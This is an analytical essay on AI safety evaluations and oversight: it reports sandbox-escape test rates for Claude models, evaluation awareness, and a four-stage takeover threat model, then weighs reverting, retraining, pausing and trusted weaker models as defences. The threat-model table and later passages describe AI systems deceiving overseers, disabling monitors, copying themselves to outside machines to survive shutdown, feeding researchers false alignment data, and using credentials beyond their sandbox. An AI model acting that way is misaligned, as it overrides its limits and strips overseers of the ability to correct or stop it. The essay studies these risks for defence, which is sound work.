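Newer models do better in tests of whether they respect a boundary. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what is probably the same test, which gives a model a routine task and places something useful just outside the sandbox.

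Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that they used what they found without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Clear instructions about the sandbox and its limits reduced how often models reached outside by 68% to 96%. With further safeguards, unauthorised use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

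This is good evidence that training and instructions can make models respect limits, though Anthropic warns that the rates don't carry over to real use. Even a 3.1% rate would matter in a large programme, because if 100 agents were independently put in such a situation, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would exceed its limits. The test doesn't measure corrigibility directly, because no one in it threatens to discard the model's work.

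Models also often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this suspicion changes behaviour.

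If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and always behaved well in those, its rate in the others would be roughly 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. If it suspected a test in 92% of them, its rate in the rest would be about 39%, and the whole improvement over Mythos 5 could be due to suspecting tests. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

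Monitoring models while they work partly avoids this problem. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight in Mythos 5.1. This is reassuring, but a monitor would miss any instances it didn't recognise.

### When reverting, retraining and pausing all fail

Lermen warns that developers might be unable to revert, retrain or pause misaligned systems far more capable than these, and sketches how that could happen in four stages. The last column of the table adds what saved copies could still do.

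| Stage | Capability it requires | Reason that misalignment provides | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system deceives its overseers or disables their monitors | Defeating several safeguards without anyone noticing | To avoid correction | Cutting the power and restoring offline copies |
| It acquires money and computers elsewhere | Running copies of itself on outside machines | To survive a shutdown | Restoring the laboratory, but not removing the outside copies |
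| It takes over other laboratories' datacentres | Break-ins far beyond any seen so far | To hold back competitors | A coordinated shutdown of many sites |
| It secures its own power and maintenance | Robotics that doesn't yet exist | To stop depending on people | Nothing realistic, in Lermen's view |

Lermen points out that AI systems have already done each part of the first two stages separately. The July incident makes this more credible, because the agents involved combined several steps that no one had directed. Even so, people shut the models down within days of understanding what had happened. The third and fourth stages require abilities that Lermen acknowledges AI systems lack today.

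An AI system could successfully obstruct a rollback only if it were both capable and misaligned and its overseers missed the problem. A very capable system that accepted correction would let people restore an earlier model, and a badly misaligned one without the necessary skills would try to stop them and fail. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these three conditions would be misleading because they are not independent. A more capable system is harder to oversee, and poor oversight lets misalignment persist.

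Reverting to an earlier model is the option a laboratory can protect best. No software can alter a disconnected disk in a locked room. A superhuman system might persuade someone to connect the disk, so the laboratory should require two people to agree and read it only on a machine the system has never used. With these precautions, the laboratory would still have an intact earlier model in the first stage, and probably later. But someone has to realise that the laboratory needs it, and in Lermen's sketch the system feeds the researchers false data that make its alignment look better than it is. Restoring the old model also doesn't stop a new one that is already running elsewhere.

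Retraining is harder to protect. Offline copies preserve the old data and code, but if nobody knows what caused the wrong aims, the same training may produce them again. The faulty system may also have written much of the research on how to prevent such aims. Pausing depends on control of the hardware, so the laboratory needs a way to cut power or network connections that no computer can override. This is no longer enough once the system runs somewhere the laboratory doesn't control.

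### An earlier model with the same fault

A laboratory could use a trusted earlier model to investigate without relying on the system under suspicion. The earlier model could read the logs, repeat a sample of the experiments and look for differences. But "trusted" can mean either that the model has passed tests of its aims or that it is too weak to carry out the harm in question.

If tests missed a fault in the newest model, they may also have missed it in earlier models, especially if each model learned from its predecessor's output. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 5% chance of introducing a hidden fault, and that every later generation inherits it. If the tenth generation turns out to be faulty, the chance of being clean is only 8% for the ninth, 44% for the fifth and 88% for the first. Real faults may fade or change between generations, but under these assumptions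 the previous model is usually a poor choice to roll back to.

The laboratory can avoid the regress by trusting a model because it is weak, since a model that can't plan sabotage is unlikely to carry it out whatever its aims. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, used this idea in experiments where the weaker GPT-3.5 helped to check code written by GPT-4. A weak model can still make mistakes, and it may not be able to follow the work of a much stronger system. People have to do more of the checking themselves the further back the laboratory goes to find a model it can trust.
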